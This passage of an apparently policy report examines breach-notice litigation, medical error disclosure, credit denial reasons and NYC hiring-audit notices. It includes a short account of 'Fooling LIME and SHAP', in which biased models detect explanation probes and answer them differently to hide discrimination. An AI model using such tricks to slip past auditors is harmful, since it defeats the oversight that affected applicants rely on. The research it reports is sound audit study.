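| 2023 | 1,320 | $516 million |
| 2024 | 1,488 | $593 million |
| 2025 | 1,822 | $516 million |

Filings tripled in three years, while the largest settlements did not grow. (For the first half of 2026, Maatman and Riley put the five largest at $309.7 million, but the five they list add up to $246.2 million.)

Other counts of suits differ, perhaps because they use different rules for state cases or overlapping suits. A lawyer quoted by the privacy association IAPP puts the 2025 figure above 3,000. The upward trend is clear, though. Masarek and Hopkins (2026), in *Class Action Litigation Report 2026*, count 7,650 federal consumer protection class actions in 2025, up from 3,878 in 2022, and attribute the rise mainly to data breaches.

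A single large breach can attract hundreds of suits, so these figures overstate how many breaches end up in court. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts 1,969 separate breaches in the first half of 2026. At that rate, well over half of the breaches that operators report to authorities lead to no class action.

### Whether exposure is an injury

A federal court will hear a suit only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. People whose data was stolen but not yet misused may not meet that test.

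The leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), concerned an automated service that the credit bureau TransUnion sold to businesses. The service compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after the service flagged his name as a potential match. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the alerts. The other 6,332 could not claim damages based only on the risk that TransUnion would send a report.

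The Court also noted a lack of evidence that the 6,332 knew about the alerts. Someone who receives a notice does know, and may worry or spend time on precautions. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court had ruled that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

Appeals courts disagree about when the risk from a breach is serious enough for a victim to sue. According to BakerHostetler, courts in the First, Second and Third Circuits, which cover much of the Northeast, consider whether hackers targeted the data, whether anyone has misused some of it, and whether it is sensitive enough to make identity theft likely. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, has been stricter. In *Tsao v. Captiva* (2021), it rejected a suit by a restaurant customer who had canceled his cards after a breach but could not point to any misuse.

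Trial court decisions in 2025 show that the outcome can depend on the details of the harm plaintiffs claim. Maatman and Riley describe a Georgia case that went forward because the plaintiff said criminals had misused his data. In North Carolina, a judge dismissed a suit by nine former employees of the restaurant chain Bojangles. Eight relied on possible future harm. The ninth reported fraudulent charges on a debit card but did not claim to have given Bojangles the card number.

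Helping victims can strengthen their case against the company. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit treated Neiman Marcus's offer of free credit monitoring as a sign that its customers faced a real risk. The offer may still have been sensible, because companies that provide monitoring are sued much less often.

None of the three factors concerns how well the company protected the data. Plaintiffs may have a stronger claim to standing against a careful company that lost Social Security numbers to a skilled hacker than against a careless one that emailed them to the wrong person. Courts consider carelessness later in the case, and few cases get that far.

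In 2025 federal courts ruled on 222 motions to dismiss breach suits. They dismissed 81 cases entirely and 69 in part, and let 72 proceed in full, so 64 percent of the cases survived at least in part. Maatman and Riley report a 67.5 percent success rate for defendants, which counts partial dismissals as successes. Judges ruled only three times on whether a case could proceed as a class action, and plaintiffs won once.

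The suit against Brinker, the owner of the restaurant chain Chili's, shows why plaintiffs prefer to settle before a judge rules on class certification. Hackers had stolen customers' card details and put them up for sale. After an appeal, the trial judge refused to certify a class, finding that the court would have to examine each customer's transactions, losses and precautions. The plaintiffs dropped the case after seven years.

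### Where the Equifax money went

The 2017 Equifax breach led to more than 300 class actions, which a federal court in Atlanta combined. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement* (2020) required Equifax to pay $380.5 million into a fund for 147 million people, or $2.59 per person. Equifax (2024) reported that about $70 million of the fund went to cash payments. The last row of the table is the remainder, since neither source gives a full breakdown.

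| Use of the fund | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash to consumers | About $70 million | 18% |
| Lawyers' fees | $77.5 million | 20% |
| Litigation expenses and awards to named plaintiffs | Up to $1.7 million | Under 1% |
| Credit monitoring, help with identity theft, notices and administration | About $231 million | 61% |

The lawyers therefore received more than all the victims received in cash. Victims with documented losses could claim up to $20,000 each, but people who had only lost time or wanted cash instead of monitoring had to share much smaller sums. Those who chose cash over monitoring could receive up to $125 each. The settlement initially capped these payments at $31 million, enough to pay only 248,000 people in full, but later allowed larger payments from money left in the fund.

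The monitoring was probably worth less than it appeared. The court cited a comparable retail price of $24.99 a month, or about $1,200 over the four years of the offer. By December 2019, more than 3.3 million people had claimed it. Even if the entire $231 million had gone to their monitoring, it would have cost at most $70 per person. The retail price therefore greatly exaggerates what Equifax gave up, although the service can still be useful.

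More than 15 million people, or 10 percent of those affected, filed a claim of some kind. That is a much higher response than most breach letters get, but it followed emails to about 105 million people, a national advertising campaign and heavy news coverage. The claims were also requests for compensation, and claiming $125 does not make a person any safer from thieves.

Insurers bore part of Equifax's costs from the breach. Its cyber insurance eventually paid its full limit of $125 million, which equals about a third of the consumer fund, though the policy also covered other expenses. Investors who had bought Equifax stock received about twice as much cash as the people whose data the hackers took. Equifax agreed to pay these investors $149 million in a separate case, according to their lawyers, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann.

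The settlement may have reduced future harm mainly by requiring Equifax to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years, with an independent assessor checking its compliance. That comes to $200 million a year, or about 6 percent of the company's 2017 revenue. A security expert for the plaintiffs thought the required measures would probably have prevented the original breach. Equifax would have spent something on security anyway, so it is unknown how much of the $1 billion was additional. Any improvement also cannot be attributed to the class action alone, because Equifax settled with two federal agencies and 48 state attorneys general as well.

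### Investigations that leave no report

A breached company usually hires outside investigators to find out how the intruder got in. If customers sue, they can demand the investigators' report, which may help prove that the company was negligent. Attorney-client privilege keeps requests for legal advice confidential, and a related rule protects documents that a party prepares for litigation. Companies often have an outside lawyer hire and supervise the investigators so that the findings count as part of the legal work.

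Courts ordered the bank Capital One and the convenience store chain Rutter's to hand over their reports, despite their claims that the reports were legally protected. Many lawyers concluded that it was safest not to have a written report at all. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that 75 percent of investigations produced a report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25 percent did afterward.

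Lawyers worry especially about recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements and the company makes only three, it could look negligent if one of the other six would have prevented a later breach. Some lawyers therefore ask investigators to leave recommendations out or deliver them orally. But the company's technical staff may need a long list of internet addresses to block, which is impractical to deliver orally. Without written recommendations, they also lose a document they could use to ask management for money. Investigators said that lawyers often get details wrong when they pass on the advice themselves.

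The lack of reports also distorts what others can learn. Several lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures may be the least documented. Lawyers also commonly refuse to give written findings to insurers and regulators, which makes it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards work and for regulators to investigate.

Unlike a company that fails to look for breaches, this one learns how the intruder got in, but it may lose that knowledge once the people who heard the explanation leave.

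The interviews do not establish how much less safe companies become. Many of the lawyers considered oral advice sufficient. Most interviewees also doubted that fear of lawsuits stops companies from testing their security before a breach, although some lawyers tone down the test results. Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot show how common a practice is, and they did not compare later breaches at companies with and without reports. Buckman and colleagues found that breached companies suffered fewer later breaches under costlier legal provisions, which suggests that the lost learning does not always outweigh the added caution.

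Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping incident response materials confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, and requiring companies to disclose specified technical evidence separately. Companies could then write frank reports and still face some accountability. Some proposals for AI incident reporting include similar protection.

### Hospitals that admit their errors

Hospitals also worry that admitting an error will lead to a lawsuit, but some have found that doing so did not increase their costs. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when its own review found that substandard care had caused an injury. It continued to defend care that it considered reasonable.

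*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, and liability costs fell by about 59 percent. However, the study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may have caused only part of the decline.

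Evidence from Massachusetts is more modest but includes a comparison group. *Outcomes in Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason for Optimism About Communication-and-Resolution Programs* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) followed similar programs at four hospitals. Only 5 percent of the events in the programs led to a claim or lawsuit. The hospitals found that 91 percent of events did not qualify for compensation, and the median payment for the rest was $75,000. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared the four hospitals with others that had no such program. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four and did not worsen at any.

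Encouraging doctors to apologize without offering compensation has worked less well. Most US states have apology laws, which prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used eight years of data from an insurer that covered 90 percent of US doctors in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for surgeons. An apology may alert a patient to an error they would otherwise have missed, and the patient can then look for other evidence.

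A breach letter with no offer of compensation is closer to an apology alone than to the Michigan program. But companies may find that program hard to copy, because a hospital can examine one patient's records and judge whether its care caused the injury, while a company that has exposed millions of people's data usually cannot tell whose losses it caused. These studies measured claims and costs, so they do not establish that the hospitals injured fewer patients.

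### When paying changes conduct

Whether a settlement deters an operator depends first on the settlement's size. Suppose a company has data on 1 million people and a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a breach by 4 percentage points, as in the retailer example. If every breach led to a settlement at Equifax's $2.59 per person, the safeguard would save the company about $104,000 a year in settlements. In 2026 Flagstar Bank agreed to pay $31.5 million over breaches affecting more than 2 million people, or at most about $16 each. At that rate the safeguard would save about $630,000 a year. If only 14 percent of breaches led to a settlement, the savings would be about $15,000 and $88,000. Avoided legal bills would add to these savings, and insurance would reduce them. Settlements can therefore justify cheap safeguards, but often not expensive ones.

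For lawsuits to encourage better security, careless companies also have to pay more than careful ones, but most breach suits end before a court decides whether the company's security was reasonable. Lawyers on both sides may take security into account when they negotiate, but they also consider the number of victims, the type of data and the company's ability to pay. Insurance could restore the incentive if careless companies paid higher premiums, but insurers need to know what caused past breaches to set those premiums accurately.

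Conduct is more likely to change when the amount an operator pays depends on how careful it was, as in Michigan, or when a settlement requires specific improvements and someone checks them. Regulators can also demand such improvements without proving that each victim lost money. This may help explain why Kesari found a larger fall in identity theft associated with notifying a regulator than with giving victims a right to sue.

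## Credit denial notices: how the reasons are produced and what they changed

A credit denial notice may help reverse the harm, because a lender that rejects an applicant by mistake can still make the loan, while a company that loses personal data can rarely get it back. Applicants who dispute errors in their credit reports often get them corrected. There is much less evidence that these notices reduce discrimination or lead lenders to build models that are easier to explain.

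### Two duties in one letter

Lenders typically use one letter to meet their duties under two laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires the letter to give the principal reasons for the denial or tell applicants that they can ask for them. If a credit report contributed to the denial, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires the letter to name the credit bureau that supplied the report and explain the applicant's rights to see and dispute it. If the lender used a credit score, Ammermann adds, the letter must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the applicant's score.

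The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed ECOA rules, known as Regulation B. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, states that meeting one duty does not satisfy the other. If a lender rejects someone over an unpaid card debt, it must give delinquent debt as the reason and cannot just mention that it used a credit report. The key factors behind the score do not count as reasons either. A lender might reject an applicant for low income when heavy card use is what lowered their score most. The letter can then contain two lists of up to four or five items each that have little in common.

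Applicants who accept a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, are not entitled to reasons under the ECOA. Rights under the FCRA depend on where the lender got its data, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental histories. If a credit bureau supplied the rental record, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute it. If the landlord supplied it directly, the applicant can ask the lender for the information but does not have the same right to a bureau's investigation.

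Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. According to the legislative history quoted in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021), Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to show applicants where their credit fell short, such as a short residence in the area or a recent change of job.

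### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on AI and credit denials (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the underlying duty to explain denials remains. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In effect, a lender could not use a model it could not explain. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to rely on the checklist in the government's sample form if it did not include the real reason.

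The National Consumer Law Center's page *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day without questioning their content. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must still "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and lenders may not leave out a principal reason. A lender that cannot identify its reasons therefore still violates the regulation, although the CFPB no longer publishes a statement about AI that says so.

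The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective July 21. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendments removed liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The notice requirements did not change. Civil rights and community groups have challenged the rule in court, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the second lawsuit.

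Colorado will require more of banks than the federal rules do. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This could help people whose bank relied on its own faulty records, which they cannot correct by disputing a credit report.

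### How a scorecard produces reasons

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. To choose the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with a benchmark and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. Regulation B does not prescribe a single benchmark, and the choice can change which reasons the applicant receives.

Suppose a lender's scorecard has four factors and a passing score of 175. An applicant scores 150, and the lender refuses the loan.

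| Factor | Applicant | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 75 | 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 40 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 70 | 30 | 27 |
| Recent credit applications | 10 | 30 | 25 | 22 |
| Total | 150 | 280 | 200 | 179 |

The next table shows how many points the applicant lost against each benchmark, with the rank of each factor in parentheses.

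| Factor | Against the maximum | Against all applicants | Against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 25 (3rd) | 10 (3rd) | 5 (3rd) |
| Card balances relative to limits | 40 (2nd) | 20 (1st) | 10 (2nd) |
| Length of credit history | 45 (1st) | 5 (4th) | 2 (4th) |
| Recent credit applications | 20 (4th) | 15 (2nd) | 12 (1st) |

A different factor ranks first under each benchmark. The applicant loses the most points on length of credit history when compared with the maximum, but most applicants lose many points there, so it does little to explain why this one failed and others passed. The same factor ranks last when the applicant is compared with the average applicant. Real scorecards often have more than four factors, so the choice of benchmark can determine which reasons appear in the letter.

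The official interpretation accepts either average as a benchmark, and any other method that produces substantially similar results. In this example, ranking against the maximum would not produce such results. Comparing with the maximum also produces negative factors for almost everyone. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* explains that even people with scores in the high 700s or 800s receive such factors, generally because they are just short of the maximum points for some factor.

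The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB also considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. A list of four suits a short scorecard better than a model with hundreds of inputs, where the four largest factors may account for only a small part of the applicant's shortfall.

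### Reasons from machine-learned models

In an additive model such as a scorecard, the points for card balances do not depend on payment history. Machine-learned models often let factors interact, so the effect of one depends on the others. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, point out that finding the reasons for a denial is straightforward for an additive model but difficult once factors interact.

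They propose a version of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The lender picks a reference applicant, such as someone it approved, and replaces that person's characteristics with those of the rejected applicant one at a time. Each replacement changes the predicted risk. Because the size of the change depends on the order, the method averages over every possible order:

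Shapley value of a factor = average change in predicted risk when that factor is replaced, over all orders

The values add up to the difference in predicted risk between the rejected applicant and the reference applicant. Suppose a model predicts the following chances of default.

| Share of card limits in use | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 60% | 6% | 16% |
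| 90% | 7% | 19% |

The rejected applicant uses 90 percent of their card limits and has missed a payment, so their predicted risk is 19 percent. The reference applicant uses 10 percent and has missed none, so theirs is 4 percent. Raising the reference applicant's card use to 90 percent adds 3 percentage points (from 4 to 7), and the missed payment then adds 12. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 2 points and card use adds 13. Averaged over both orders, card use accounts for 8 points of the 15-point difference and the missed payment for 7, so card use is the leading reason.

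If the reference applicant instead uses 60 percent of their limits, card use adds 1 or 3 points, depending on the order, and the missed payment adds 12 or 10. The averages are 2 and 11, so the missed payment becomes the leading reason, although neither the model nor the rejected applicant has changed.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that, in a common type of lending model, values can add up exactly even if the lender chose an unsuitable reference group. Grouping related inputs causes another problem, because a large value for "revolving credit" could come from heavy use of card limits, a high balance or a low limit, and the applicant would need to respond differently to each.

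In an additive model, a factor's Shapley value is the difference between the two applicants' points for that factor, so the method reduces to the scorecard calculation. When factors interact, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, although software can get the answer from 1,024 combinations. Thirty factors have more than a billion combinations, so lenders need shortcuts or have to group the factors.

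### How often explanation methods disagree

SHAP is the most common software for calculating Shapley values. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Because the alterations are random, LIME can give different reasons for the same applicant on different runs. In a test on synthetic data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME.

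*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared explanation methods on several datasets, including one of German loan applicants, and found that the methods often identified different features as most important. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 84 percent had encountered such conflicts in their work, and many had no principled way to decide which explanation to trust.

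A test in computer security found more agreement. In *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), LIME and SHAP identified the same three most influential features in 91.4 percent of 500 decisions to flag suspicious activity. Most of the other 43 decisions involved two features of nearly equal importance. A lender could defend naming either factor in such a near tie. But the paper describes its SHAP tool as incompatible with the model that made those 500 decisions, so it is unclear what the comparison measured. Lending models may also have many overlapping inputs, which leaves more room for disagreement.

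Agreement would not prove that the reasons are right, since both methods can make the same mistake. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built biased models whose explanations looked harmless. LIME and SHAP both test a model with artificial inputs, and the biased models detected these inputs and responded to them differently. A lender could hide discrimination the same way, and an auditor who saw only the explanations might miss it.

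### Reasons that applicants cannot act on

Even an accurate reason can be poor advice. The applicant in the scorecard example needs 25 more points to pass. Their score falls furthest below those of applicants who just passed on recent credit applications, but full points there would add only 20. Reducing card balances could add up to 40, which would be enough by itself. A longer credit history could also be enough, but would take years.

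Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such explanations depend on assumptions that often fail. A change in a model's input may not correspond to anything a person can do. Changing one factor can also affect another, so someone who changes jobs to raise their income may lose points for having been in the new job only briefly. The model may change before the applicant reapplies. And a change that helps with a loan may hurt the applicant in other parts of life, which the lender knows little about.

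They also point out that the lender gains power by choosing which factors to mention. A lender could favor factors that are hard to contest or that steer applicants toward its own products. To give better advice, it would need to know more about each applicant's circumstances, which would leave applicants with less privacy.

This criticism mainly concerns the educational purpose of the notice. A reason that an applicant cannot change may still reveal a mistake. Someone who has lived at the same address for 20 years has reason to suspect an error if the letter cites "length of residence". The notice's value for detecting discrimination depends mainly on whether the reason is true. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes, a lender that could give an unfaithful explanation could cite an innocuous factor when it had relied on a protected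 characteristic.

### Faulty notices

Some lenders fail to give proper reasons even when they know them. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, summarized a July 2025 webinar in which Federal Reserve examiners described the most common violations. Lenders frequently gave inaccurate or vague reasons, such as "outside of risk tolerance" or "credit score below bank policy". They also left out credit scores because they wrongly believed they had to disclose a score only if it was the main reason for the refusal.

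The sample form contributes to these errors. It lists 23 possible reasons, and a lender that rejects someone because another bank wrote off their card debt may be tempted to tick "collection action or judgment". The examiners explained that the lender must instead add "charge-off" to the form. This requirement was one of the main points of Circular 2023-03, but it is also in Regulation B, so it still applies after the circular's withdrawal.

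Ammermann, who was also a Federal Reserve examiner, described similar faults in 2013, including inaccurate, ambiguous and confusing reasons. Such faults evidently still occurred twelve years later. Neither account gives the share of letters with these faults, so they do not establish whether notices have improved. They do suggest that legally requiring lenders to give reasons is not enough to make those reasons useful.

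### Whether notices correct errors

These federal duties apply in every state, so researchers can't compare states with and without them. One possible alternative is to compare business loan applicants by revenue. A company with annual revenue above $1 million gets reasons for a denial only if it asks in writing, while smaller companies get much the same notice as consumers. But lenders may treat all businesses alike, which would weaken the comparison, and the results might not apply to consumers.

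The best evidence that notices can help concerns mistakes in credit reports. For its 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 1,001 consumers review their reports from the three main bureaus with expert help. It found that:

- 26 percent identified at least one potentially important error and disputed it
- 21 percent got a bureau to change at least one report
- 13 percent saw their credit score change as a result
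- about 5 percent moved into a better risk category, which could mean a lower interest rate.

About four out of five people who filed disputes therefore got some change to their credit reports. But a change does not prove that the original entry was wrong, since a bureau may delete information it cannot verify. For a 2015 report, the FTC again contacted people with unresolved disputes. Of the 121 who took part, nearly 70 percent still believed that at least some of the disputed information was inaccurate.

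The study did not test denial notices. Its participants had help reading their reports, and most had not just been denied credit. The number of errors that notices correct depends on how many rejected applicants request their reports. Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 people because of their credit reports, and 5 percent, or 50 people, have an error serious enough to put them in the wrong risk category. If one in ten of those 50 requests the report and successfully disputes the error, the notices help five people. The real number could be higher, because harmful errors are probably more common among rejected applicants, and those who suspect a mistake are more likely to check.

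Later complaint data suggest that errors remain a problem. More than 80 percent of the complaints the CFPB received in 2024 were about credit reporting, most often about incorrect information. But complaints are not confirmed errors, one person can file several, and credit repair companies file them in bulk. As with identity theft, the number of complaints doesn't show whether the problem is getting worse.

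Notices plausibly help some applicants correct errors, then, although nobody knows how many. There is less reason to think they have made credit reports more accurate in general. Consumers have had the right to dispute a report since the FCRA of 1970, yet four decades later bureaus changed the reports of one in five participants in the FTC study. Bureaus earn most of their money from lenders and other businesses, so a consumer who is unhappy with one cannot easily switch to another. However, reports might have been even less accurate without the right to dispute them.

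### Whether people learn from their scores

A randomized experiment provides firmer evidence on whether notices educate consumers. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports on more than 400,000 borrowers from the student lender Sallie Mae. The lender regularly emailed some of them to say that they could view their credit score, and sent no such emails to a control group. Borrowers who received the emails became less likely to have overdue accounts, and their average score rose slightly. In a survey of some participants, those who had received the emails were also less likely to overestimate their score.

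Because Sallie Mae assigned the emails at random, they very likely caused the difference. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for almost any other effect of credit notices. But the borrowers received repeated reminders about a score rather than a letter refusing them credit. Someone who has just been refused a loan may be more attentive, or may be too discouraged to act. The experiment also did not test whether people benefit from a list of reasons.

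The borrowers changed their behavior. If borrowers pay their bills more reliably after learning their scores, they and their lenders benefit, but the model that produces the scores may be no more accurate or fair than before.

### Whether notices reduce discrimination

The evidence that notices reduce discrimination is weak, mainly because they arrived together with other reforms. The original ECOA of 1974 banned discrimination based on sex and marital status. The 1976 amendments extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and other characteristics, and required creditors to give reasons for denials. If discrimination fell afterward, one cannot tell whether the ban, the notices or wider social changes caused the fall.

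Even the effect of the ECOA as a whole is hard to establish. Elliehausen and Durkin (1989) subtitled their survey of the research *An Agnostic Review of the Literature*. An official at the National Consumer Law Center credits the law and Regulation B with reducing discrimination since the 1970s (quoted in Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), but the statement comes from a press release about a lawsuit and includes no before-and-after comparison. According to the same release, lenders still deny mortgages to applicants of color at higher rates than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. That gap could reflect discrimination or differences that the data do not capture, and readers cannot tell from it how large the gap would be without notices.

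Individual notices may also reveal little discrimination. An applicant learns why the lender rejected them, but not whether it approved someone else with the same weaknesses. A biased loan officer can reject a Black applicant for high debt and overlook the same debt in a white applicant, and the stated reason would sound ordinary. Detecting this requires data on many applicants, which regulators can demand but a rejected applicant usually cannot.

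A reason may also be accurate and still work against a protected group. PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A letter that cites an applicant's rental history would not reveal such a pattern, and there is now less legal recourse if someone else discovers it. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement before the new rule took effect. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the FTC stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026.

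Notices may still deter lenders from openly using race or sex, because a lender that did so would have to admit it or lie. Notices also produce records. Collazo notes that lenders generally have to keep consumer applications and related information for 25 months, which lets examiners compare the stated reasons with the data behind each decision. Any deterrent effect therefore probably depends on whether examiners make that comparison.

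### Whether lenders build more explainable models

Having to give reasons motivates lenders to choose models they can explain, and some seem to take this seriously. Nair and colleagues, who worked in Wells Fargo's model risk department, present a method for finding reasons and also discuss properties that make a credit model easier to explain, such as monotonicity. In a monotonic model, for example, a higher income never increases an applicant's predicted risk if everything else stays the same. Without this property, an applicant could follow the advice implied by a denial letter and end up with a worse score.

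But the paper proposes methods and does not show what Wells Fargo or any other lender would have built without the duty. Banks have other reasons to prefer understandable models. Supervisors expect banks to test their models, and managers want to know why a model might fail in a recession.

Lenders can also comply without simplifying their models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees, from complex models that a second method explains afterward. Regulation B permits both if the reasons are accurate. Collazo describes earlier CFPB guidance that emphasized this flexibility, since a lender need not explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness. The duty to give reasons may therefore have created more demand for explanation software than for simpler models.

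*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study by the research group FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, found that some software tools could reliably identify the features behind a model's decisions, but that the tools varied in quality. A lender can therefore meet the duty to give reasons while using a complex model if it chooses and tests its tools carefully, though the law does not require any particular test.

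In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets complained that a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, does not address the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The audits would add more than the guarantee, because the ECOA already entitles most rejected applicants to an explanation.

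An auditor could take a sample of rejected applications, improve the factors named in each denial letter and run the applications through the model again. If the predicted risk barely changed, the letter probably gave the wrong reasons. The auditor could then repeat the test with a different explanation method or reference group to see how many applicants would have received different reasons. Lenders already have to keep the application records needed for this test, but they would also need to keep the version of the model that made each decision.

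## Notices to people judged by automated systems in hiring and public benefits

An organization that uses software to help reject a job applicant or reclaim someone's benefits could owe that person up to three notices. A notice of use tells people that software will assess them. A notice of decision tells them the outcome, sometimes with the reasons and a way to contest it. A notice of fault would tell them that someone later found the system had wronged them. New York City requires employers to provide notices of use, but few job seekers can find one. Benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan sent large numbers of letters about suspected overpayments and left recipients to disprove the software's mistakes. None of the main laws on automated decisions requires a notice of fault.

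### New York City's notices to job applicants

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers employers in the city that use certain software to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and must post a summary of the results. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and explain how to request an alternative process. The employer does not have to grant that request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

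The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, which is 0.8 in this case. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

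For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

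The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. But Gerchick and colleagues found little more in a longer search. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours, they had located 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

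Those who did find an audit learned little from it. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reported ratios between groups' selection rates can also mislead, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose an audit shows that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If 30 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women in that group advanced, the ratio for all 300 applicants is 0.69.

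### Why employers can decide that the law does not apply

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that scores applicants on five equally weighted criteria, one of them the software's ranking, can conclude that it owes no notice, even if the ranking often determines who gets an interview. Another employer with the same software may be covered because it gives the ranking slightly more weight, but applicants don't see the software or the weights.

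Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and they may have been right. When a notice is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, considers its software exempt, sends its notices by email or is breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but could not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

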